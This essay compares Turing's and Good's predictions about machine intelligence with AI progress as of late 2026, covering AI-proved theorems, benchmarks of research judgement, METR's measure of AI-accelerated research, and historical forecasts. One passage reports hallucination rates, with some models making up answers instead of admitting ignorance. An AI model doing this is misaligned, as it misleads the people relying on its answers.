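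Good's definition requires a machine to do far better than the best person, not to solve everything. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* summarises a Quanta Magazine article by Torres (2026) as reporting that OpenAI released more than 370 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt. No human mathematician has produced anything like that in a month. A sceptic can object that companies publish successes and keep quiet about failures. P versus NP, the most famous question in computer science, is still open, and the Oxford researcher Varun Kanade thinks it will need new methods. But mathematicians have not solved it either, so it does not show that machines fall short of Good's definition.

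AI has also overtaken people at finding mistakes, or at least it helps them find mistakes faster. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Masullo had said it was far from ready.

Mathematicians also explain their results to each other, and AI systems have done this badly. One of OpenAI's October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards proving it for much of her career. Her husband, Aaronson (2026), quotes her in *The Mathocalypse* as saying that the paper was "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without help from an AI. She complained that it included irrelevant citations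 and used earlier results without explaining why they applied. At that point hardly anyone had understood any of the new proofs. Written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the code. The website that hosts Anthropic's 3-SAT paper labels it as partly understood by people.

OpenAI describes its manuscripts as "raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. People still do much of this work. Within two days of the 3-SAT announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof, and Fortnow advised readers to start with O'Donnell's.

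This shortfall may not be deep. When Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's model Astra to state clearly what one part of the proof established, the model pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the paper. So a machine can explain a proof when a person knows what to ask, and O'Donnell and Kintali may also have had AI help. Nobody has measured how well machines and mathematicians explain proofs, so the evidence consists of complaints, but it is enough to show that in October 2026 machines were not far ahead of the best human writers of mathematics.

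The usefulness of a result doesn't show how much skill it took to find. Human theorists also prove results with no practical use, and people don't think them less intelligent for it. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method does something cleverer than trying every possibility only on inputs with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store such an input, so the refutation has no practical use as it stands. It does, however, remove the support for many other results that assumed the hypothesis.

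### Judgement and guesswork

A mathematician with a new idea has to decide whether it is worth a year's work before anyone can check it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a similar judgement by giving language models 92 pairs of research proposals on AI safety and asking which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 per cent of the time. The researchers estimated that people would agree 77 per cent of the time.

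Guessing would give the right answer for 50 per cent of the pairs. If we assume, as with Turing's interrogators, that a judge either can identify the right answer or tosses a coin, the best model identified it without guessing for about 20 per cent of the pairs and people did so for about 54 per cent.

Even the 20 per cent may overstate the model's ability. Somebody who guessed on all 92 pairs would get 55 or more right about 4 per cent of the time, and testing several models makes it more likely that the best score was partly luck. Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test in November with three newer models and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. The other two models scored near chance. All three were much better than their predecessors at mathematics but no better on this test.

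In principle, agreement with experts could understate a machine's ability, because a machine with far better judgement than the experts would often disagree with them. But for a perfect judge to score 60 per cent, the labels would have to be wrong for 40 per cent of the pairs. Experts may be that bad at predicting which research will succeed, but the rerun would still be odd, since a better judge's choices should not look random. Showing that the machines have superior judgement would take other evidence, such as proposals that they backed against expert opinion and that then worked.

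Another weakness concerns facts. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions and records how often they guess when they don't know the answer. What it calls the hallucination rate is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions the model declined to answer).

In November 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did not give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one about 59 per cent of the time and otherwise replied that it did not know. The rate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 50 per cent in October. Two of Google's models did far better, with rates of 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

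These figures compare models with one another, so they are weaker evidence than TASTE that people do better. The low rates for Google's models also show that language models don't have to have this fault. But Good's definition requires one machine to excel at every intellectual activity, so it is not met by one machine that admits what it doesn't know and another that is better in other ways. Judging the limits of one's own knowledge is surely an intellectual activity. We would not rank a scholar above all others if they made up answers to half the questions they could not answer.

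Models can prove hard theorems and still make up facts, plausibly because errors in formal proofs are easier to catch. When a model writes a false step in Lean, the proof checker rejects it, and the model can try again any number of times. A false date or an invented reference looks just like a true one, and nothing in the conversation rejects it. A bad research proposal isn't rejected immediately either, and may take a year to fail.

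### The verdict for 2026

No machine known to the public in December 2026 meets Good's definition. The results on research proposals are enough to show this, because the definition covers all intellectual activities and people appear to do better at this one. Some of the laboratories' unreleased models may judge research well, but nobody has published evidence that they do.

Because Good wrote "all", though, his forecast can fail even if it got a good deal right. No person comes close to meeting his definition either. Someone who settled Valiant's conjecture and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis within six weeks would be among the greatest mathematicians alive, even with poor taste in AI safety research. If Good had written "many" instead of "all", his forecast would have come true by 2026, a quarter of a century late.

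Good wanted a machine that could design better machines, and that does not require excellence at everything. Poor spelling would not matter for this purpose. Poor judgement about research matters much more, because someone has to decide which designs to build. A machine can partly make up for bad judgement with speed. If it cannot tell which of two ideas is better, it can try both, provided that a trial takes few resources and gives a clear result. The failure on TASTE therefore shows that AI does not meet Good's definition, but it does not settle the question of the intelligence explosion. The speed of AI research is better evidence on that question.

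### Measuring the explosion

On 5 November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had given METR access to internal data. METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

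This is the nearest thing so far to a measurement of the process Good described. Machines are helping to make better machines, which are arriving sooner. Anthropic's models have become useful to their own designers while still falling short of his definition, whereas in 1958 he expected machines to become really useful only just before the explosion.

There are reasons to treat the estimate with caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up, so readers have to trust METR's reading of material they can't see. The estimate also covers only one company and only well-specified tasks. Machines do best on such tasks, so the estimate provides little evidence about whether their judgement is improving at the same rate.

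A single doubling of research speed is also not an explosion. Suppose a new generation of models used to take a year. If research speed doubles once and stays there, ten generations take five years instead of ten. If each generation instead takes half as long as the one before, any number of them fits into two years, since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2. METR compared only two periods, which is too few to distinguish these cases. A series of such estimates would be needed to show whether the rate keeps rising.

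Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company either observes a large enough speed-up or expects one. In an amended filing for its sale of shares on 10 November, the company said that it had met the threshold, and that it based this on expectations about future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. It had reason to overstate the acceleration, because rapid progress appeals to investors, and reason to understate it, because crossing a safety threshold brings scrutiny. METR thought that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

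### People in charge

Good's argument was about machines that design other machines without needing people. A doubling of speed is compatible with people doing a great deal of the work. Suppose that a share f of research time goes on work that AI can do s times as fast, while people do the rest as before. If the steps follow one another, research speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If AI does its share of the work ten times as fast as people did, research doubles in speed when that share, f, is about 0.56. People still do the other 44 per cent at their old speed, which takes up nearly 90 per cent of the new total time. For research to go ten times as fast, AI would have to take over more than nine-tenths of the work, however quickly it did its share.

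The formula simplifies real research, since people can do several things at once and METR measured how quickly models improve, not how researchers spend their day. But it shows why acceleration with people in charge tends to run into a limit, as each further gain makes the human part a larger share of what remains. An explosion of the kind Good imagined needs machines to take over that part too, including deciding what to try.

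Neither METR nor Anthropic reports that a model has designed its successor without people. The 3-SAT result is a step in that direction, because a model found a new algorithm with no human input, and designing algorithms is part of AI research. But the model had a precise goal, and Lean could confirm that it had succeeded. Building a better model is a vaguer goal, because somebody has to decide what counts as better. Testing the result can also take weeks and a great deal of computing power.

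### Two readings of the same autumn

Some people think the Riemann proof means that Good's machine is close. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. Yudkowsky points out that, over three decades, people had named this problem as a sign that dangerous AI was near. Earlier successes might have been on problems that happened to suit machines, but nobody can say that of a problem chosen beforehand. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making AI better at making AI. He compares the result to a private company announcing that it has a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent. Weapons need about 90 per cent, but the same process might reach that level.

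His point about selection is strong for mathematics, but it does not address the possibility that mathematics as a whole happens to suit machines, which matters more for Good's definition. Computers can check answers more reliably in mathematics than in any other intellectual activity. Whether the methods carry over to AI research depends on how much of that research a machine can test quickly and with few resources. Some of it clearly can be tested this way, such as making a program run faster, but choosing between research proposals cannot, and the models tested in November did no better than chance at it.

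Yudkowsky also mentions that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035. Their error should make people less confident that Good's machine is a long way off. But they were wrong about the kind of task machines do best, so the error gives less reason to expect an equally sudden advance in judgement.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, read the same events differently. They accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the idea that it could automate AI research. But they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They also expect people and organisations to adapt slowly, and think that this,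 more than AI's abilities, will determine how fast AI changes society.

The argument about organisations has little bearing on whether somebody builds an ultraintelligent machine, because a machine could meet Good's definition even if no organisation used it. It is a better objection to Good's claim that the machine would be the last invention people need to make, because an invention still has to get through laboratories, factories and regulators.

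If the gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks keeps growing, machines could far surpass people at everything a computer can check and never meet Good's definition, which covers "all" intellectual activities. The autumn's evidence mostly fits this picture, with great advances in proof and none in judging proposals, although 92 pairs is a small sample. Yudkowsky's conclusion could still hold if enough of AI research turns out to be testable. Machines might then improve one another rapidly despite poor judgement, and later models might acquire better judgement.

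## Hardware, money and method: were the reasons for the dates sound?

Turing assumed that computers would have about 125 megabytes of storage by 2000, and that people would find a way to fill it with a good program. The storage arrived on time. EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes a secondhand Pentium II desktop computer from the late 1990s with 128 megabytes of memory, slightly more than Turing's figure. A previous owner may have added some of it, but the amount was not unusual. Windows XP, released in 2001, needed at least 64 megabytes, according to Coding Horror's *The World's Slowest Windows XP System*.

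The storage arrived even earlier if it is counted as Turing counted it. He included magnetic tracks, which held 94 per cent of the Manchester machine's digits, so a modern computer's hard disk should count too. Desktop computers had disks of more than 125 megabytes by the mid-1990s. A shortage of storage therefore can't explain why the judges at Dartmouth in 2000 were right 91 per cent of the time; nobody had a program that used the space well enough.

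### LLaMa in Turing's units

The language models that later met the 70 per cent figure are far larger than Turing expected. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which interrogators correctly identified in only 44 per cent of five-minute games when it had a persona, has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. At 16 binary digits each, they take up

405 × 10⁹ × 16 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹² binary digits,

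or 810 gigabytes, some 6,500 times Turing's estimate. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. SemiAnalysis lists it as using a compact format of about 4 digits per parameter, which still makes it about 11,000 times Turing's figure. OpenAI does not publish the size of its leading models, but the research group Epoch AI has estimated GPT-4o at around 200 billion parameters.

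On a logarithmic scale, LLaMa's storage is close to the middle of the range of estimates Turing quoted for the human brain, 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits.

Turing may have been less wrong than the factor of 6,500 implies, because LLaMa holds much that the imitation game does not require. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that about 25 per cent of the training text was mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent was code and 8 per cent was in languages other than English. None of this helps much in impersonating an introverted young person who likes slang.

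### Could 125 megabytes be enough?

LLaMa's success shows that 6.5 × 10¹² digits are enough to meet Turing's figure, but a smaller model might do it too. 10⁹ digits can hold a model with 62.5 million parameters at 16 digits per parameter, or 250 million at 4 digits. EXO Labs describes an experimental design that allows each parameter only three values and so needs about 1.58 digits per parameter, which would raise the number to about 630 million. These figures don't include the space needed for the conversation.

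There appears to be no published imitation game with a language model this small. The nearest evidence is *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, which tested models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Even the smallest, compressed to 4 binary digits per parameter, would need 28 times Turing's storage. In three-minute group chats, people correctly identified a model with 14 billion parameters as a machine 64 per cent of the time and the largest model 74 per cent of the time, but their accuracy had no clear relation to model size. Only 17 people took part, and they judged three others at once without knowing how many were human, so we cannot convert these scores to Turing's.

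*The Collective Turing Test* (2025) also found that a bigger model is not always a better imitator. Its 203 participants read online discussions and correctly identified the human discussion 56 per cent of the time against Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, and 66 per cent against GPT-4o. However, they could not ask questions, and 70 billion parameters is still 280 times as many as 250 million. But Zhang and colleagues listed size among the things that matter when a model imitates people in conversation, along with training on conversations and a memory of earlier exchanges.

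ELIZA is a better reason to think that 125 megabytes might be enough. It needs a tiny fraction of that space, and interrogators in the three-party experiment correctly identified it as the machine 77 per cent of the time. A small language model would have to do only slightly better to bring that down to Turing's 70 per cent. It might not, since GPT-4o without a persona did slightly worse than ELIZA, but success would be less surprising than LLaMa's size suggests. Making interrogators guess at random would be much harder.

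Turing was wrong about speed, at least for language models. He thought computers probably did not need to be faster than they were in 1950. A language model does roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to produce each token, so a model with 62.5 million parameters needs about 125 million operations per token. At a million operations a second, far faster than any computer of 1950, one token would take about two minutes, and the machine would produce perhaps two words in the whole game.

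By the late 1990s this had changed, but only for very small models. EXO Labs' computer, which TechSpot reports ran at 350 megahertz, produced about one token a second from a model with 15 million parameters. That is some 230 words in five minutes, enough to keep up with a typist, although the model only writes simple stories. EXO Labs estimated that a model with a billion parameters would produce 0.0093 tokens a second, or about three in five minutes.

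### Sixty programmers and a child

To write LLaMa's parameters by hand in fifty years, at Turing's thousand digits a day, would take

6.5 × 10¹² / (1,000 × 365 × 50) ≈ 355,000 people,

instead of Turing's sixty, and they would also have to know what to write. Someone did try a version of the manual method. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, describes CYC, a knowledge base that a team had by then been feeding with facts and rules of thumb for over a decade. He doubted that systems like it would persuade sceptics that superintelligence might come soon.

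The "more expeditious method" that Turing wished for turned out to be much like his child machine, a short program with many blank sheets. EXO Labs ran its models with a program of about 700 lines by Andrej Karpathy. If each line has 40 characters of 8 digits each, the program has 224,000 digits, or about seven and a half months' work at Turing's pace. The program that trains a large model is longer, but still tiny compared with the model's parameters.

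Training fills the blank sheets. The model gives a probability to every possible next token in a passage, and the training program then changes each parameter very slightly to make the token that actually follows more likely. Meta repeated this over 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. In the next stage, which is closer to Turing's rewards and punishments, people compare the model's answers, and further training makes the preferred answers more likely.

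Meta also chose LLaMa's training text by trial and error, much as Turing had proposed to choose a child machine. It trained several small models on a mixture of sources, used the results to predict how a large model would do, and repeated this with other mixtures.

Turing compared teaching a machine to bringing up a child, and he badly underestimated how much teaching it would need. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 89,000 years to get through LLaMa's training text, if a token is three-quarters of a word. No teacher had to provide that text, since much of it was already on the web. Turing was thinking of a pupil and a tutor, and did not foresee that a machine could learn most of what it needed from text people had written for other purposes.

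His hope that a machine taught in this way would make human mistakes without "special coaching" has also failed so far. In the Turing Hotel chats, people made about twice as many spelling mistakes as the models, and their messages averaged 5.3 words, less than a third as long as the models'. Jones told UC San Diego that language models can show the same fallibility as humans "if given the right prompts", but such prompts are special coaching.

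### Good's forecasts, one by one

Nobody has built the ultraintelligent machine, so Good's predictions about its design can only be compared with the most capable systems of 2026, and most of the predictions fit those systems.

| What Good expected | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Large computers running at a billion pulses per second by about 1980 | processors reached this speed in 2000 | 20 years late |
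| Large grants by about 1980, thanks to people and computers working closely together | AI researchers had to use ever cheaper machines | wrong by its date |
| A huge number of parts working in parallel | standard for training and running large models | right |
| A very large artificial neural net | the basis of all leading language models | right |
| Training partly by reward and punishment | common, after training on text | right |
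| High linguistic ability | reached in the 2020s | right |
| An ordinary computer and an information-retrieval system under the machine's control | models run programs and search for information | right |
| Connections by miniature radio | link strengths are numbers in a computer's memory | wrong |

Of his engineering forecasts, Good was surest about the pulse rate, for which he wrote "surely", and he was wrong. The Cray-1, one of the fastest computers of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million pulses a second. In March 2000, AMD and Intel both began selling processors that ran at a billion pulses a second. Good was right about neural nets, though he was much less definite about them, writing only "likely". Jones and Bergen describe language models as connectionist systems, meaning neural nets, that learn from the statistics of language and from reinforcement.

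Good's argument for parallel working has held up well. Bostrom noted in 2000 that IBM's planned Blue Gene supercomputer would rely on massive parallelism rather than much faster processors. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the French company Mistral trained its model on 4,000 Nvidia processors for about two months. Each processor contains thousands of arithmetic units, so the total is in the millions, as he had guessed.

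Good thought it "a great waste" to have only a small proportion of a machine's parts active at once, and did not foresee that leaving most of them idle would be efficient. The language model Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, less than 4 per cent, because the parameters it skips take up memory but need no arithmetic.

Good suggested radio as a way to connect physical neurons. Language models don't need it because their connections are numbers in memory, and the same arithmetic units work through billions of them in turn. His suggestion that links should have a fixed set of strengths has come true in a way, since a 4-bit parameter has only 16 possible settings before scaling. But his learning rule, in which a successful link has a small chance of moving up one step, has not been borne out, because training calculates the direction in which to change each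 parameter.

### What the money bought

Good estimated that simulating a brain would cost a hundred billion dollars, and he doubted anyone would spend more than £100 million. US consumer prices have risen roughly tenfold since 1964, so those sums are about $1 trillion and nearly $3 billion today.

For the rest of the twentieth century he was right to be doubtful. Bostrom quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who recalled that AI researchers used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers by the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later that decade. Computers were getting cheaper just as fast, so for decades researchers had about the same computing power, roughly a million instructions a second. Good had expected the opposite for 1980.

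The money became available later. Epoch AI (2026) reports that AI companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each. Each costs several times what Good thought obtainable, and investors are paying for them before an ultraintelligent machine exists. At $30 billion each, about 33 data centres would cost as much as his simulated brain.

Falling prices mattered as much as larger budgets. Mistral's 4,000 processors, running day and night for two months, used about 5.8 million processor-hours. If each hour cost $5, the training run cost $29 million, or about 1 per cent of the sum Good thought might be available. That figure excludes salaries and failed experiments, but he would have found it astonishingly low for a neural net with a trillion adjustable links.

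### What was missing in 2000

A supercomputer planned for 2000, the year of both deadlines, helps to distinguish a lack of resources from a lack of knowledge. Bostrom mentions that the US Department of Energy had ordered it from IBM for $85 million. It was to perform 10 trillion operations a second. By his rule of thumb of about one byte of memory for each operation per second, it would have had about 10 terabytes, enough to hold twelve copies of LLaMa's parameters. At full speed, it could have run LLaMa at about twelve tokens a second.

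If somebody had been given LLaMa's parameters in 2000, the model could probably have met Turing's figure on time. But nobody then had the resources to train a model that large, even if they had known how. On a machine running at 10¹³ operations a second, the training would have taken about 120,000 years. Good's whole £100 million would have bought about eighteen such machines, which would have cut the time to some 6,700 years.

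For a model that fits in Turing's 125 megabytes, the answer is different. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the number of operations grows with the square of the model's size. A model with 250 million parameters then needs

3.8 × 10²⁵ × (0.25 / 405)² ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations,

which the same supercomputer could have done in about seventeen days. If a model that small can meet the 70 per cent figure, the hardware to build it existed in 2000 and people did not know how. Nobody has tested whether it can.

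The knowledge was certainly missing. In 1997 Bostrom wrote that backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each parameter should change, worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well. Researchers now use it to train models with trillions of parameters. The shortages of knowledge and hardware were connected, because nobody could find out that the method worked at a large scale without large machines to try it on. Turing correctly identified programming as the main problem, but he wrongly thought that fifty years would be enough to solve it and that the solution would need so little storage, speed and teaching.

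Good's resources also came later than he expected, but this explains less of his error. Companies now spend far more than he predicted on machines that mostly follow his outline, and none of these machines meets his definition of ultraintelligence. Resources could still be the problem, since no single project has spent his trillion dollars. But his claim that ultraintelligence would cost only twice as much as ordinary human ability looks doubtful. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 13 times as much as LLaMa's. A defender of Good could reply that LLaMa never had a person's ordinary abilities in every field, so nobody has yet been able to test his claim by doubling the budget.

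## How the two forecasts compare with others of their time

Turing and Good both missed their dates, and neither derived his date from an argument. The most famous other forecasts about machine intelligence made between 1950 and 1965 did worse, although the people who made them were building the programs themselves.

### Ten years for chess

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the American founders of AI research, announced their forecasts at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Simon gave the address, but *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) presents it as joint work. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the wording. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition", would "discover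 and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and would write music that critics considered to have real aesthetic value. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them.

Simon and Newell had more evidence on which to base a forecast than Turing did. With their colleague J. C. Shaw, they had written a program that found proofs of mathematical theorems. Another program played a fair game of checkers, several played chess at a basic level, and a computer at the University of Illinois composed music. Simon admitted that such successes were still very few.

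The ten years ended in November 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997, thirty-nine and a half years after the address. Deep Blue never held the title, but the phrase about the rules suggests that Simon and Newell were thinking of playing strength. They also expected progress to come from programs that imitated human insight, but Deep Blue relied mainly on speed, examining some 200 million positions a second. Many early researchers believed that a machine that mastered chess would have mastered the core of human thought, according to a history that Coefficient Giving quotes, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

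When the theorem forecast came true depends on what counts as important. EQP's proof of the Robbins conjecture came 39 years after the address, but few people outside algebra had heard of the problem. VP ≠ VNP is certainly important, and its proof came 69 years after the address. People had posed both questions, so a strict reader could object that the machines did not "discover" either theorem.

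### Twenty years for any work

Simon's best-known forecast was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date it to 1965, when it appeared in his book *The shape of automation for men and management*. Coefficient Giving traces it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980.

In the 1960 essay, Simon used the economic principle of comparative advantage to answer whether machines would manage corporations. If a machine can process 1,000 invoices or repair two pumps in an hour, and a person can process ten invoices or repair one pump, the machine is better at both jobs. But each pump the machine repairs leaves 500 invoices unprocessed, compared with ten if the person repairs it. As long as machines are scarce, it is more efficient to have people repair the pumps.

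Coefficient Giving doubts that Simon was predicting machines with human-level intelligence, because he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. But comparative advantage determines who does the work, not what machines can do. Simon wrote that machines would be able to do all of it, so the caveat softens his forecast less than it seems to. Machines could not do all of it in 1980 or 1985, and they still can't in 2026, when the best models are worse than people at choosing between research proposals.

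Elsewhere in the essay, Simon expected people to keep their advantage over machines in flexible problem solving, in using their senses and hands, and in moving over rough ground. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that these predictions had held up remarkably well, unlike Simon's forecasts about AI. Simon could be right about jobs despite being wrong about AI because comparative advantage would have left people some work whether or not machines advanced as he forecast.

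### Never, for translation

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, made the opposite mistake. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), he recalls that in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world spending more than half his time on machine translation. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the effort had grown to the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers. He thought many of them were pursuing an impossible goal: fully automatic translation as good as an average qualified translator's.

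Bar-Hillel's argument is in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. His example is the sentence "The box was in the pen," which comes after a boy called John has looked for his toy box and found it. A reader knows at once that this pen is a playpen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work this out. The American mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that a machine could settle the meaning of any word by looking at enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for a reader who already knows that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens.

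His colleagues usually asked why nobody could give the machine that knowledge. He answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Even an encyclopedia would not be enough, since what people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. A machine might make such inferences, but nobody had seriously proposed how to get it to make them when a person would.

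Bar-Hillel put his conclusion in stronger and weaker forms. In the appendix, he said that the goal would not be reached in the foreseeable future, while in the main paper he called it unattainable "altogether". In *The Future of Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1962), he wrote that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach" that of qualified people. The weaker claim was right for decades. Oettinger (1963), who worked on machine translation at Harvard, broadly agreed with the critique. The stronger claim, about every imaginable program, was wrong, since current language models handle the box-and-pen example correctly. An occasional bad translation would not make Bar-Hillel right, because his standard was an average translator, who also makes mistakes.

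Yehoshua Bar-Hillel correctly argued that translation requires broad knowledge of the world, but he was wrong to think a machine could not acquire it. In 1962 he dismissed hopes of using learning machines for translation as premature at best. Language models have since gained something like his "universal encyclopedia" from training on trillions of words, without anyone compiling it by hand.

Bar-Hillel also gave a good explanation of why optimists set their dates too early. He borrowed the name "80% fallacy" for their belief that the last fifth of a problem will take a fifth of the effort. Suppose a program settles sixteen words of a twenty-word Russian sentence and leaves three possible translations for each of the other four. Those four are the hard ones, but the program looks nearly finished because it has cut tens of thousands of possible versions to 3⁴, or 81.

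### How far each forecast slipped

One way to compare these forecasts is to divide the time an event took by the time the forecaster allowed for it. For events that have not happened by December 2026, this ratio is only a minimum.

| Forecast | Made in | Years allowed | Years taken | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing: interrogators right at most 70% of the time | 1950 | 50 | 75 (three-party test, 2025) | 1.5 |
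| Simon and Newell: chess champion | 1957 | 10 | 39.5 (Deep Blue, 1997) | 4.0 |
| Simon and Newell: important theorem, lenient reading | 1957 | 10 | 39 (Robbins conjecture, 1996) | 3.9 |
| Simon and Newell: important theorem, strict reading | 1957 | 10 | 69 (VP ≠ VNP, 2026) | 6.9 |
| Simon: any work | 1960 | 20 | more than 66 | over 3.3 |
| Good: intelligence explosion in 1978 | 1962 | 16 | about 64 so far | about 4.0 or more |
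| Good: ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | 1964 | about 37 | more than 62 | about 1.7 or more |
| Good: ultraintelligent machine around 1994 | 1970 | 24 | about 56 so far | about 2.3 or more |

The last row uses the date "c. 1994 ± 10", which Coefficient Giving takes from page 69 of Good's 1970 paper. Bar-Hillel has no row because a forecast of "never" cannot be expressed as a number of years.

Turing's forecast is the most accurate by this measure, but the ratios depend on the wording of each forecast. The theorem forecast has a ratio of 3.9 or 6.9, depending on how "important" is read. Turing's ratio would fall to 1.3 if we accepted the organisers' count for Eugene Goostman in 2014. It would still be rising if his forecast had required a machine to pass as human under unlimited questioning by experts.

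Ratios also make long-range forecasts look better. Turing's forecast was about 25 years late and the chess forecast about 30, yet their ratios are 1.5 and 4. Good's three forecasts concern much the same machine, and the one that allowed the most time has the lowest ratio. If nobody has built the machine by then, that ratio will reach 2 in 2037 and 4 in about 2110.

### A score for Good

The Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, does not depend on how late an event is. If "more probable than not" meant 51 per cent, Good's score is

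(0.51 − 0)² ≈ 0.26.

Somebody with no opinion, who said 50 per cent, would score 0.25. If the machine had arrived on time, Good would have scored 0.24 at 51 per cent, so his score at that probability depended little on the outcome. But he stated only a minimum probability. If he privately meant 75 per cent, he scores 0.56, and at 90 per cent he scores 0.81. A sceptic who gave the machine a 10 per cent chance would score 0.01.

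Turing's "I believe" does not give even a minimum probability. It could mean 60 per cent confidence, which would score 0.36, or 99 per cent, which would score 0.98. His 1951 broadcast is a little easier to score, because he called success by the end of the century "probable". If that means more likely than not, the 1951 forecast scores above 0.25, like Good's.

### Studies of past forecasts

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied a database of 257 predictions about AI that researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with human-level abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and used the date for superintelligence unchanged if the forecaster mentioned only that.

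The forecast dates often differed by fifty years. The most common choice was 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 34 of the 95 forecasts. Simon's twenty years and Good's 1962 and 1970 forecasts fall in that range, while Turing's fifty years and the 37 years in Good's 1964 forecast are longer. The study found little support for a popular joke that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

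Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that 62 forecasts by experts looked just like 33 by non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had apparently misread a spreadsheet column that recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Good, Ray Kurzweil and three others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

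Armstrong then regrouped the data by profession. The share of forecasts that fell 10 to 25 years ahead was 54 per cent among researchers working on human-level AI, 47 per cent among futurists and 27 per cent among other AI researchers. The groups are small, but their forecasts differ, perhaps because people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

Armstrong and Sotala also thought it significant that 15 failed forecasts resembled the rest. But every forecast that had come due by 2012 had failed, because nobody had built human-level AI. The resemblance shows that people have kept predicting AI a similar number of years ahead, which is a reason to suspect the later forecasts but doesn't prove them wrong.

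*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated the faulty comparison because nobody had yet noticed the error, but its case studies do not depend on that comparison. One concerns the 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, whose organisers thought that ten scientists could make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction in two months. The organisers were among the best-qualified people in the world, and their proposal was careful and well planned, but it was badly wrong. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, attacked the field's optimism in 1965 and was right on many points, including that good chess programs were still a long way off.

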